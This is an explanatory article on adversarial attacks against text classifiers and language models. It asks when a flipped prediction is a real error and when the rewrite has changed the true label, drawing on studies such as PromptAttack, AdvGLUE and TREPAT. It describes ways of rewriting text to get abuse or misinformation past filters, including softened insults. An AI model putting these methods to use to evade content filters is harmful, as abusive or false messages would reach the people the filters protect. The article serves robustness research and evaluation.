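# Label validity in adversarial text rewritten by language models

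## When is a changed prediction a correct answer?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate email, toxic or harmless comments, and positive or negative reviews. Some classifiers are trained for one such task, and others are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction. Researchers look for classifiers' mistakes with adversarial attacks, in which they alter a text that the classifier labels correctly and see whether its answer changes. Many attacks misspell a word or swap in a synonym. A language model can rewrite the whole sentence, and the new text may deserve a different label. If it does, a classifier that switches to that label is correct, so researchers can't count every changed answer as a mistake.

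The victim classifier is the model under attack, and the rewriter is the language model that produces the altered text. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide from the open-source natural language processing (NLP) library TextAttack, broadly defines an adversarial example as "an input designed to fool a machine learning model". Research papers usually use a criterion that a program can check. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, an attack fools the classifier when f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x is the original text, x′ is the altered text and f gives the classifier's label for each. Such a change is a prediction flip, and the raw attack success rate is the share of attacked texts with a prediction flip.

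That count does not depend on the true label of x′, which is the label that competent readers would give the text if they followed the task's own definition. Some papers write the true label of a text x as O(x), where O is an "oracle", an imagined judge who is always right. A label change occurs when O(x′) differs from O(x), and the label preservation rate is the share of rewrites that readers still give the original label.

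### Why images are easier

Researchers working with images can usually ignore the possibility that an attack changes the true label. The attack adds noise too faint to see, so a panda still looks like a panda even if the classifier now labels it a gibbon. In text, a single "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room*. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, states the assumption behind most of the image work, which is that the correct label stays the same as long as the change stays within a set bound, so a robust model should answer as it did before. This assumption can fail even for images. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, cite vision research in which the permitted distance does not match the real boundary between classes, so a small change can cross that boundary.

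Text can't be altered with faint noise, because even the smallest edit replaces a whole character or word, and some words affect the label far more than others. In a constructed example, a one-sentence film review reads, "The film is slow and never earns its ending." The task is to label the reviewer's overall verdict as positive or negative, and this review is negative. Replacing "film" with "movie" doesn't change the verdict. Replacing "never" with "fully" is also a one-word edit, but it turns the complaint about the ending into praise.

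Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, warned as early as 2019 that altering a text must not change its "should-be" output. If the correct answer changes along with the prediction, the example no longer shows a mistake by the model. Few of the attacks the survey covered took this into account. Attacks commonly use a distance limit instead, counting a flip only if an automatic measure puts x′ close enough to x. That measure is a proxy for human perception and has no access to the true label.

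### Three rewrites of one review

Suppose that the victim classifier labels the original film review negative, and that a rewriter then produces three new versions. These are constructed too:

- The faithful rewrite: "The film drags, and its ending feels unearned."
- The reversed rewrite: "The film is unhurried and fully earns its ending."
- The open rewrite: "The film is unhurried, and its ending will not work for everyone."

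The classifier answers "positive" to all three, which makes a raw attack success rate of 100%.

The classifier's changed prediction on the faithful rewrite is a mistake, and it exposes a real weakness. The rewrite keeps both complaints but words them differently, and anyone who understood the original would call it negative. The classifier may have relied on "slow" and "never", which the rewrite removed.

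On the reversed rewrite, the classifier's change from "negative" to "positive" is correct. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, using a review that ranks a film among an actor's "best" screen work. Replacing "best" with "top" preserves the praise, while replacing it with "worst" turns it into condemnation. The classifier changes its prediction both times, and the paper notes in a footnote that its prediction for the "worst" version is correct.

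A rewrite is ambiguous when competent readers disagree about its label or cannot decide on one. For example, one reader may see a recommendation with a caveat where another sees a polite warning to stay away. A "positive" prediction on such a rewrite is neither a demonstrated error nor a demonstrated success. Asking more readers will settle some of these cases. In others, readers remain split because the sentence supports both readings, and a scheme with two labels has no label for such a sentence.

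Here are all the combinations, including those in which the classifier does not move:

| True label of the rewrite | Prediction flips to "positive" | Prediction stays "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (still negative) | Classifier error: a valid success | Correct answer: the attack failed |
| Changed (now positive) | Correct answer, though the raw rate counts a success | Classifier error that neither success rate counts |
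| Ambiguous | Undecided, though the raw rate counts a success | Undecided: no success on either count |

The raw attack success rate is the share of all attacked texts whose prediction flips (the whole middle column). The valid attack success rate is the share of all attacked texts whose prediction flips while the true label stays the same (the top cell of that column). If 80 of 100 constructed reviews flip, and readers find that 30 of those kept their label, 40 changed it and 10 are ambiguous, then the raw rate is 80% and the valid rate is 30%. The 50-point difference comes from the 40 reviews whose new prediction is correct and the 10 ambiguous ones.

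The table is for a task with two labels. With more than two, a changed prediction can still be wrong after the true label changes. For example, if the rewriter turns a sport story into a business story and the prediction changes from "sport" to "science", the new prediction is wrong. In every case, a prediction is correct only if it matches the rewrite's own true label.

Zhou and colleagues define misclassification as any change of prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x). In their table of cases for a sentiment task, however, they compare the prediction with the new label, so a review whose sentiment has been reversed is not misclassified when the prediction flips too. The table is correct, and the formula gives the same result only when combined with its companion condition that the meaning stays close enough to the original.

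Preserving the meaning is also a stricter condition than preserving the label. "The film is loud and never earns its ending" makes a different complaint from the original but is just as negative, so it would score lower on a test of meaning preservation even though its true label is unchanged. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* likewise distinguishes edits that change the meaning but preserve the label from edits that change both.

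### When the label changes and the classifier does not notice

The error in the right-hand column usually gets too little attention. Suppose the classifier is given the reversed rewrite, "The film is unhurried and fully earns its ending", and still predicts "negative". Because the prediction hasn't changed, an ordinary attack log records a failed attack and a robust classifier, even though the classifier has missed a complete change of verdict.

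Chen, Ji and Evans define an adversarial example as a text on which the model and the oracle disagree, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), which covers both kinds of error. In a two-label task where the model was right about the original, they disagree if only the prediction changes (a fickle adversarial example) or only the true label changes (an obstinate one). When both change, as with the "positive" prediction on the reversed review, the model and the oracle still agree, so the text is not an adversarial example.

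One of their obstinate examples comes from a task in which the model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. Both questions are about the difference between analog and digital systems. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, the model still classified the pair as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, compared with 92.2% for the original pair.

They also found that training against one error can worsen the other. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and kept replacing random words with synonyms during training to teach the model to ignore small changes of wording. This cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But attacks that swap in a single antonym, which succeed when the model overlooks the change, became more successful, rising from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for the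 related model RoBERTa. A lower success rate for attacks that try to change the prediction can therefore mean that the classifier now ignores wording that matters.

These antonym figures also assume that replacing a word with its antonym changes the correct label. Chen, Ji and Evans point out that this is not always true. For example, changing "great weather" to "bad weather" does not affect the inference if the conclusion depends on another part of the sentence. They chose tasks where a label change was likely, and argue that antonyms change the meaning most of the time. When the label stays the same, a model that keeps its answer is correct but is still counted as wrong.

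### Adversarial and counterfactual examples

An edit can also be meant to change the text's true label. The 2023 paper *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* describes two studies of these counterfactual examples, in which the edit is usually as small as possible. Kaushik and colleagues minimally edited test examples in this way, and Gardner and colleagues argue that such examples show where the correct boundary between labels lies. If a classifier labels both the original and the edited text correctly, its predictions depend on the part of the text that determines the label.

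A classifier should keep its prediction after an adversarial edit that preserves the label, but change it after a counterfactual edit, which changes the label. The reversed film review could go into either test set, and the same "positive" prediction would count as correct in the counterfactual set and as an error in the adversarial one. An attack that reverses the review by accident has in effect produced a counterfactual example, and the classifier's correct answer is then counted as a successful attack.

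### Must an attack keep the label?

There is no agreed definition of a successful adversarial example. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues found that leading attacks did not share one. They propose that a successful example fools the model and follows some linguistic constraints, but this definition leaves open which constraints to use.

Many researchers would require an adversarial rewrite to preserve the text's true label. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) explains that success becomes trivial if an attack may change the label at will. For example, rewriting a negative review as a positive one can make a sentiment classifier predict "positive", but that prediction is correct.

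The other side starts from what attackers want. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to get a message past a filter with its abuse intact and does not care how visibly the text has changed. The researchers therefore treat small edits and polished language as secondary goals. They also criticize most attack papers for testing on tasks such as sentiment analysis, where it is hard to say what a real attacker would want.

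On this view, much of a text's meaning may change, but this does not mean the label may change too. Chen, Gao and colleagues give preserving "adversarial meaning" the same top priority as fooling the detector, and they define that meaning separately for each task: abusive language for a toxicity filter, illegal or time-wasting messages for a spam filter, and inauthentic comments for a detector of fake reviews. These definitions nearly match those of the labels themselves. The argument removes the requirement that everything else in the text stay the same.

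Their own human evaluation shows that the purpose test can be severe. For each attack, they sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts per task. Three annotators scored every pair: 2 if the adversarial meaning was fully preserved, 1 if the text had become ambiguous, and 0 if none of that meaning was left. BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, changed the classifier's prediction on 56.8% of the texts in one toxicity dataset and 40.4% in another, but its altered toxic texts averaged only 0.35 out of 2. Since scores were whole numbers, at least 65 of the 100 texts must have lost the abuse altogether, so an attacker who wanted to be abusive would have gained little from these successful attacks.

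Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*), give another answer to the argument. In many settings a human reads the text after the machine has passed it, so the attacker has to care about readers' impressions. A fake review must not look machine-made to shoppers, and a phishing email must look plausible to its recipient. They quote Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), who call a text valid when humans perceive in it the same "semantic properties of interest" as in the original. Hate speech that nobody perceives as hateful may get past a filter, but it has next to no effect on people. On that reasoning, an attacker with a purpose usually needs the text to keep its original label.

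Tonni and colleagues then measured suspicion by having annotators rate film-review sentences from 1 (surely written by a human) to 5 (surely altered by a computer). Originals averaged 2.05 and attacked versions 2.42. Nobody asked these annotators whether the review was still positive or negative, so a low score is not evidence that the label is still correct. "The film is unhurried and fully earns its ending" would probably look entirely human, even if the original review was negative. The article also covers only attacks on characters and words, and leaves paraphrasing with language models to future work.

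The two definitions can agree on a softened insult. In another constructed example, a toxicity filter blocks "You're an idiot and nobody here wants your posts". The sender rewrites it as "You are not very bright, and people here would rather you stopped posting", and the filter lets it through. Readers would still call the comment toxic, and the sender has delivered the abuse, so the attack succeeds under both definitions and the filter has made an error.

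A still softer version reads, "I disagree with you, and I think your posts need more detail." The filter correctly passes this one too. The definitions again give the same result, since the comment is ordinary criticism and the sender who wanted to demean somebody has failed.

A rewritten message can achieve the attacker's purpose even when the classifier labels it correctly. Suppose a filter passes the comment "How brave of you to keep posting." The target, who knows the history, feels the sneer, but an annotator who sees only the sentence may read encouragement. If the task's definition of toxicity covers veiled contempt and the annotators can see the thread, the true label may well still be "toxic", and the filter has made an error. If the definition covers only open abuse, the filter has applied it correctly, even though the comment hurt the target. That harm is worth recording, but it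 is a matter for the site's policy, because training the classifier harder on the same definition would not remove it. A measurement of classifier error must therefore use the true label, and a study that also examines whether attackers achieve their purposes needs to count that separately.

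## How does a language model's rewrite change the true label?

A word-substitution attack lists candidate replacements, usually synonyms, for each word it may change, then tries them until the prediction flips. A sentence of ten words with five candidates each has about 60 million possible versions, but every replacement comes from the lists. Researchers can therefore limit changes to the true label by controlling the lists, for example by removing antonyms. They can also see exactly what changed, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

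Adversarial changes to a text often produce bad English. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, reprint examples from AdvGLUE++, a collection of texts that earlier attacks had altered by character and by word. One original describes Doctors Without Borders as an international aid organization. The altered version reads "doctors without margin is an external tending governance". Most of the substitutes are somewhat related to the words they replaced, but the sentence no longer describes the charity.

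A language model that rewrites the whole sentence can choose words that fit together, reorder clauses, merge sentences and pick a new construction, so the result usually reads much better. But its wording isn't limited to a list, and it may leave no original text unchanged for an edit to stand out against. In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) write the altered text as x′ = x + δ, where δ is a change drawn from sets of candidates. That notation suits a swapped word, but a full paraphrase may replace every word, in which case δ is a different sentence.

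Some attacks combine the two approaches. In *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models*, Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues (2025) have a model paraphrase the sentence, then alter the words that most affect the prediction. On two sentiment tasks, they report 29–85% more deception than the best existing methods they analyzed, with the meaning preserved to a similar extent. However, a review can keep most of its meaning but no longer express the same verdict, so preserving meaning to a similar extent does not show that the additional changed predictions are errors.

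### Two demands in one request

An attack request usually asks the rewriter for a sentence that means the same as the original but receives a different label, as in Lin and colleagues' example. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) similarly defines an adversarial sentence as one that keeps the original meaning and is misclassified.

The rewriter must preserve a text's meaning and change its classification. It can do both only where the victim classifier makes mistakes, because if the meaning is unchanged, so is the true label, and a different prediction must be wrong. The rewriter therefore has to find wording that misleads this particular classifier, often with no information about which wording would do so. The request also tends not to specify who should do the classifying, so a rewriter that turns a negative review into a positive one has fully met the requirement to change the classification,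 but it has done so by changing the meaning and therefore the true label.

A rewrite can flip a classifier's prediction much more easily by changing the true label than by causing an error, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a two-label classifier labels 95% of rewrites correctly, whether or not their true label has changed, and 100 out of 1,000 rewrites have a changed label. The prediction flips correctly on 95 of those 100 and mistakenly on 45 of the other 900. So 68% of the flips are correct answers, even though 90% of the rewrites kept their true label.

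Researchers who want counterfactual examples send language models a very similar request on purpose. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asks GPT-4o for the smallest change that flips a sentence's sentiment, while preserving structure and meaning "as much as possible". In its example, "I love this movie" becomes "I dislike this movie". Flipping the sentiment conflicts with preserving the meaning, and "as much as possible" resolves this by letting the model change the meaning where the label requires it.

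Language models seem to be good at changing a text's true label. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), GPT-4 reached a label flip score of 97.2 on IMDB film reviews when given step-by-step guidance. The researchers used no human annotators for another part of the study, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to validate whether an edit flips the label. Still, an attack calls for a rewrite close to the ones these models readily produce when the goal is to change the label.

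A request for a paraphrase can avoid the conflict. *TATRA* (2026), a method that classifies a text with the help of several paraphrases of it, tells the model to keep a film review's sentiment at the same level on a five-level scale from terrible to great, and to keep a news headline in the same topic category. Such an instruction does not guarantee that the label stays the same, but nothing in the request encourages the model to change it.

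Lin and colleagues instead leave meaning out of the attack instruction in a later experiment, where one model attacks the text and another repairs it. The instruction asks for the opposite of the correct label and allows changes to at most two letters, so the letter limit is the only safeguard against changing the true label. Even one letter can reverse the meaning, as in a constructed example where "The ending is not worth the wait" becomes "The ending is now worth the wait".

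### PromptAttack and its filter

Xu, Kong and colleagues call their attack PromptAttack. Its request to the language model has three parts. The original input gives the text and its correct label, the attack objective sets out the two demands, and the attack guidance describes the kind of edit to make. The nine kinds of edit range from typos and synonyms to paraphrasing the sentence or changing its syntax. The same model both rewrites the text and is the target of the attack, which is why the paper's title refers to a model fooling itself.

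The researchers tested Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and GPT-3.5 on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In SST-2, a model classifies the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI, RTE and QNLI, it judges whether one text supports or answers another. In one setup, the researchers included five sample edits in the request and tried all nine kinds of edit on each text. If several rewrites fooled the model, the researchers kept the one most similar to the original.

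A "fidelity filter" then checks the rewrite. Character and word edits may change at most 15% of the words. This limit doesn't apply to sentence-level edits, since a paraphrase could hardly meet it. Every rewrite must also reach a minimum BERTScore of about 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the task. BERTScore compares two texts by matching their words' representations in a language model. If a rewrite fails either check, the original text replaces it and the attack on that text fails.

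Xu and colleagues report success rates with and without the filter. These are the results for the setup with sample edits and all nine kinds of edit. The averages count the two versions of MNLI separately:

| Victim model | SST-2, with filter | SST-2, without filter | Average, with filter | Average, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 48.39% | 99.86% | 40.08% | 72.63% |
| Llama2-13B | 75.37% | 99.71% | 61.80% | 83.17% |
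| GPT-3.5 | 75.23% | 94.05% | 48.34% | 59.15% |

These results are from 2023 and cover models now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how robust current classifiers are. The researchers themselves call the unfiltered rates "meaningless" because they think an adversarial text should keep its original meaning.

The gap between the columns does not measure the share of changed labels. Llama2-7B often copied the format of the sample edits and returned the original sentence, an arrow and a second version, and the filter easily caught these malformed outputs. But a rewrite with a new label can pass the filter, because neither check tests the label. If the classifier then predicts the new label, PromptAttack counts the rewrite as a successful attack.

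The results for single kinds of edit have the same problem. On SST-2 with GPT-3.5, swapping up to two words for synonyms succeeded on 6.44% of texts when the request included sample edits, paraphrasing on 39.18%, and changing the syntax on 48.87%. Freer edits produced more flips, but they may have done so through more misleading wording, more changed verdicts or both. Even adding at most two "semantically neutral" words succeeded on 33.66%, and one of the published additions is "effectively", which is not obviously neutral in a review.

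### Six kinds of label change

A rewrite can change the true label in at least six ways, and a single rewrite may combine several of them. Xu and colleagues give the original label and the model's prediction for their published examples, but no reader's label for the rewrite, so some of the readings below are open to dispute.

A rewrite changes the true label most plainly when it reverses a claim. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku, asked to edit the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Both versions still conclude that America is not ready for the cars, so the label for the essay's overall stance might stay the same even though the label for that comparison would change.

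Softening keeps the facts but makes them sound less bad. One sample paraphrase in *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) changes a statement that quarterly revenue dropped 15 percent to say that it "only dropped 15 percent". The accompanying explanation treats the meaning as unchanged. The figure is the same, but "only" makes the drop sound small, and on a financial task with positive, neutral and negative labels, some readers might label the new sentence neutral instead of negative.

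Added hedges weaken a claim. In a constructed example, "The jokes don't work" becomes "The jokes may not work for some viewers", which could appear in a favourable review. Das and Dodge (2025) report in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* that GPT's paraphrase of a political statement added the words "not known to". They suggest that the resulting ambiguity led a classifier to call the statement false. A fact-checker could give one verdict on whether something happened and another on whether it is known to have happened.

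Rewriting can also remove hedges. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) describes how AI revisions of essays by second-language writers turned tentative personal positions into firm, institutional-sounding directives. Rewriting can therefore add a verdict to a lukewarm text, as well as remove one.

A rewrite can change the true label by dropping the clause that conveys the sentiment. In one SST-2 review, the critic jokes that a filmmaker should keep his ski mask, "as robbery may be the only way to pay for his next project". GPT-3.5 paraphrased this without the robbery, writing that the mask "may provide the necessary means to finance" the project. The insult depended on the idea that nobody would willingly fund him again. A reader may still guess the joke from the mask, but otherwise the sentence is odd advice with no clear verdict. GPT-3.5 labelled the paraphrase positive, and PromptAttack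 counts this as a successful attack.

Content that a rewrite adds can outweigh the original content it keeps. Another review complains that *Chelsea Walls* gives an audience virtually nothing interesting to focus on and calls it a "triple-espresso endurance challenge". The rewrite puts "despite" in front of the complaint and calls the challenge "exhilarating", so the reason for the original verdict becomes a concession before praise. GPT-3.5 changed its answer from negative to positive, and many readers would probably do the same.

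Finally, a rewrite can move a judgement to a different object. In a constructed example, "This is a lifeless adaptation of a gripping novel" becomes "This is a gripping adaptation of a lifeless novel". The words are the same, and the reviewer still likes one work and dislikes the other. But the task is to label the reviewer's opinion of the film, so the true label changes from negative to positive.

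A rewrite can change the true label for one task but not for another. Das and Dodge describe a fake news item about COVID-19 that used words such as "hoax" and "misinformation". Llama rewrote it as an upbeat tip about checking accuracy. A commercial sentiment scorer rated the original 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive, and the rewrite 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive. This could well change the label for a sentiment task, but the victim classifier was sorting real news from fake. If the rewrite makes the same false claim in a friendlier tone, its true label is still "fake", and the classifier's new answer, "real", is an error.

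### Label changes without an attack

A language model may change a text's true label when rewriting it, even if nobody asks it to. The clearest evidence concerns offensive language. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of the roughly 70,000 requests. One paraphrase replaced a homophobic slur used as a form of address with "individual".

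Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal or polite, informal, derogatory, or taboo, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Two of them labelled each sentence. Paraphrasing kept the class of 87.1% of the formal sentences, 51.8% of the informal ones, 37.9% of the derogatory ones and 15.6% of the taboo ones. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or formal.

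Some of this movement must be ordinary disagreement between annotators, and sentences in the highest class could only move down. However, sentences in the lowest class rarely moved up, the only direction open to them, and a statistical test rejected equal rates of upward and downward shifts (p < 0.0001). The result covers one model and sentences chosen for their offensive vocabulary, so the percentages don't carry over to film reviews. But if a similar model rewrites abusive comments to attack a toxicity filter, many of them may become harmless because the model paraphrases politely. Running the same rewriter with a plain paraphrase request would show how much of the label change comes from the attack request.

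Outside offensive language, the evidence is weaker and mixed. Das and Dodge ran an automatic sentiment scorer on news texts and their GPT paraphrases, scoring each from −1 to 1 as positive minus negative sentiment. The original and paraphrase differed by more than 1, which guarantees a change of sign, for about 0.45% of texts, and by more than 0.5 for about 6.86%. Das and Dodge consider a flip more likely than not in the larger group, but that group would also include a text that fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and stayed positive.

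*CLEAR* (2025) examined how Llama 3.1 rewrites arguments when asked to improve them, a task that gives a model more freedom than paraphrasing does. Sentiment scores fell by more than 20% in 335 texts, rose by more than 20% in 211 and changed by no more than 20% in 203. The study concludes that the model tends towards a more neutral tone, but the average score fell only from 13.18% to 11.39%, so the tendency is slight even though many individual scores rose or fell considerably.

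Abdulhai and colleagues found a stronger move towards neutrality when people let a model do much of the writing. In a randomized trial, 100 participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without a model, according to an automatic judge. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and many of these essays were generated rather than rewritten, so the figure doesn't measure how often a rewrite changes the label.

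The second experiment is closer to an attack, because the models edited existing text. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised 86 student essays from 2021, using an expert's comments on each draft. Under general revision instructions, the models increased positive wording by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed any category of emotional wording by less than 5%. The edited essays also tended to become more favourable to self-driving cars. A model that tones down insults may therefore make an argument more emotional and push it towards one side.

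## How often do human readers find that the label has changed?

Several studies have asked people to label attacked texts, and their results differ widely. In one study, readers kept the original label for 93% of the texts that had fooled the classifier. In another, annotators approved only about 10% of the texts that a range of attacks had produced. Most of this work is dated because it tested attacks that could only swap words, mainly on sentiment classifiers from the time of BERT. It still matters because newer studies of language models have mostly asked people other questions instead of asking them for the label.

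### Swapped words

In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), Xu and colleagues compared three attacks on a classifier of short Yelp reviews. They tuned each attack until the classifier's accuracy fell from about 97% to about 75%, then sampled 50 altered reviews per attack. Crowdworkers who had passed a quiz read each review without seeing the original and chose "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". For unaltered reviews, 86% of their answers matched the original sentiment, 6% gave the opposite sentiment and 7% were "cannot tell".

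Of the three attacks, TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms, preserved the original sentiment most often. Readers still saw it in 69% of cases, saw the opposite in 21%, and could not tell in 10%. For HotFlip, which uses the classifier's internal calculations to find the most damaging swap, the figures were 57%, 27% and 15%. For TYC, they were 33%, 33% and 34%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the methods "cheat" by flipping the sentiment. This fits part of the results for TextFooler and HotFlip, because readers saw the opposite sentiment in their reviews much more often than in unaltered ones. TYC's even split looks more like the answers people would give about text they can't follow, and readers rated its reviews very unnatural 34% of the time.

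The figure of 10% comes from AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark for testing how well language models withstand attacks. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five tasks covering sentiment, duplicate questions and inference. An automatic filter kept only the texts that fooled BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. Human annotators then labelled the remaining texts, and a text passed if at least four out of five annotators gave it the original label. About one in ten passed, so they describe around 90% of the generated examples as invalid or ambiguous.

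The share of labels that had changed could be lower than 90%, because a text also failed if the annotators split three to two in favour of the original label. If each annotator independently had a 70% chance of giving a text its original label, a simple majority would keep that label for 84% of texts, but only 53% would get the four votes needed to pass.

The automatic filter may also have raised the share of changed labels, because it requires a text to fool all three classifiers. If an attack really reverses the verdict of a review, three good classifiers will all switch to the new, correct label. The filter treats these correct predictions as errors, so it favours texts whose label has changed.

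AdvGLUE is also evidence that attacks can work without changing the label. Annotators had confirmed the labels of its texts, and the average score of the model ELECTRA still fell from 93.16 to 41.69 on the finished benchmark, which includes some test cases written by people. A large fall was likely, since the texts had been chosen because they fooled similar models.

### Subtracting the readers' own mistakes

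Researchers who propose an attack often test it on very few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 15 papers that propose attacks. In 12 of them, people checked the label. Ten of those 12 gave the number of participants, and in eight it was six or fewer.

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers for film and Yelp reviews and kept only the altered texts that fooled the classifier. In the part of the survey about labels, each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order and labeled each one positive or negative.

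Participants chose the label recorded in the dataset for 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper's introduction therefore says that they would put 28.14% into a different class from the original. But they also disagreed with the recorded label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. Some may have misread a review or clicked carelessly, 59 participants had only limited working proficiency in English, and some recorded labels may be wrong.

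Readers disagreed with the recorded label on 28.14% of the attacked texts, but they also disagreed on 11.22% of the originals. Subtracting this baseline leaves 16.92 percentage points, or 60% of the disagreement, that can be attributed to the attacks. For TextFooler, readers disagreed on 14.1% of texts, only 2.9 points more than on the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nor was it significant for three other attacks. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest replacement words, 33.4 points remain after the subtraction.

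Subtraction is only a first approximation, because a reader can also make a mistake about a text whose label has changed. With two options, that mistake produces the original label and hides the change. Let *e* be the readers' error rate on originals, *c* the share of altered texts with a changed label, and *d* the share of altered texts on which readers disagree with the original label. If readers make mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, then:

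d = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

The first term covers changed labels that readers notice, and the second covers unchanged labels that they get wrong. With *d* = 0.2814 and *e* = 0.1122, *c* is about 0.22, five percentage points more than simple subtraction gives.

The same data also fit a very different assumption, that the attacks reversed no labels but garbled some texts so badly that readers had to guess. If 44% of the texts were like this, readers would again disagree with the original label 28.14% of the time. The attacks probably reversed some labels and garbled other texts, since participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. A "cannot tell" option would have helped to separate reversed texts from garbled ones, especially for BAE and CLARE, where 55.4% of answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

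### When people write the attacks

Morris and colleagues found that automatic attacks succeed much less often under stricter constraints, which raised the question of whether valid attacks by word substitution are possible at all. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to attempt such attacks and showed them after each attempt how a RoBERTa sentiment classifier responded.

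As practice, the workers first wrote their own film reviews to fool the classifier, and 80% of these succeeded. They then swapped words in existing reviews without having to preserve the meaning, and succeeded with 86%. When they had to preserve meaning and grammar, their success rate fell to 49%. The fair comparison is between 86% and 49%, since both tasks involved swapping words in existing reviews.

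The workers did not always follow the stricter instructions. Other people rated the sentiment of the resulting texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each text. Only 58% of the successful attacks had kept the original sentiment. Multiplying this by the attack success rate gives a valid attack success rate of roughly 28%, although this ignores the texts that the researchers left out because their average rating was exactly neutral.

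Of the workers' unsuccessful attacks, 90% kept the original sentiment, compared with 58% of their successful ones. This gap would be expected if many of the changed predictions were correct. The same workers wrote both groups of attacks under the same instructions, so careless raters or unclear originals alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

Mozes and colleagues also ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews. These preserved the sentiment in 82–93% of their successful examples, and TextFooler had the highest rate. Using human attackers therefore doesn't guarantee a valid label, even when they have read the instructions and understand the review.

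### Rewrites by language models

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first of these studies to use a language model. Its method, LLM-Attack, finds the words that most affect the prediction and prompts ChatGLM for 15 synonyms for each. The language model never rewrites a sentence, so LLM-Attack is still a word-substitution attack.

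Two evaluators labelled the successful attacks on sentiment classifiers. Their answers matched the recorded label for 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts and 90.2% of the originals. TextFooler and BAE, given the same added constraints as LLM-Attack, scored 78.3% and 77.2%. All four percentages are consistent with 92 judgements, for example 46 texts labelled by both evaluators. If that was the sample size, LLM-Attack's score is one judgement below that of the originals. The result is encouraging, but such a small sample can't rule out a moderate rate of label change.

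GPT-4 and the two human evaluators also picked the texts that were the most grammatical, the easiest to understand and the hardest to recognise as altered. Both GPT-4 and the humans favoured LLM-Attack. GPT-4 did not label the sentiment, so only the humans' answers are evidence about label changes.

TREPAT, the method in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), gives the language model more freedom. The model rephrases parts of a text, then TREPAT splits each rephrasing into small changes and tries combinations of them until the classifier's prediction flips. The classifiers it attacks detect propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news.

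Two linguists compared TREPAT with the best older attack on 350 texts where both attacks had succeeded. They judged which version kept the meaning better and could also answer "both" or "neither". Where they had a preference, they chose TREPAT in 64% of cases for propaganda, 66% for false claims, 69% for rumours and 75% for hyperpartisan news. On the texts that both linguists assessed, they agreed on 75% of the clear choices.

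These percentages don't measure how often TREPAT preserved the label. The better of two versions may still have changed it, even if the worse one kept it. Suppose a bridge opened in 1960, and the false claim "The bridge opened in 1950" is rewritten as "The bridge opened in 1960" in one version and "The bridge was opened by the mayor in 1950" in the other. The first version is now true. A linguist could correctly prefer the second without being asked whether either claim is false.

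Przybyła and colleagues also report that language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that stray too far from the original. TREPAT's filter removes most of these before the attack, so the linguists judged only a selection of the model's changes. A study that used whole rephrasings might well get a worse result.

### Lies, truths and a plain paraphrase

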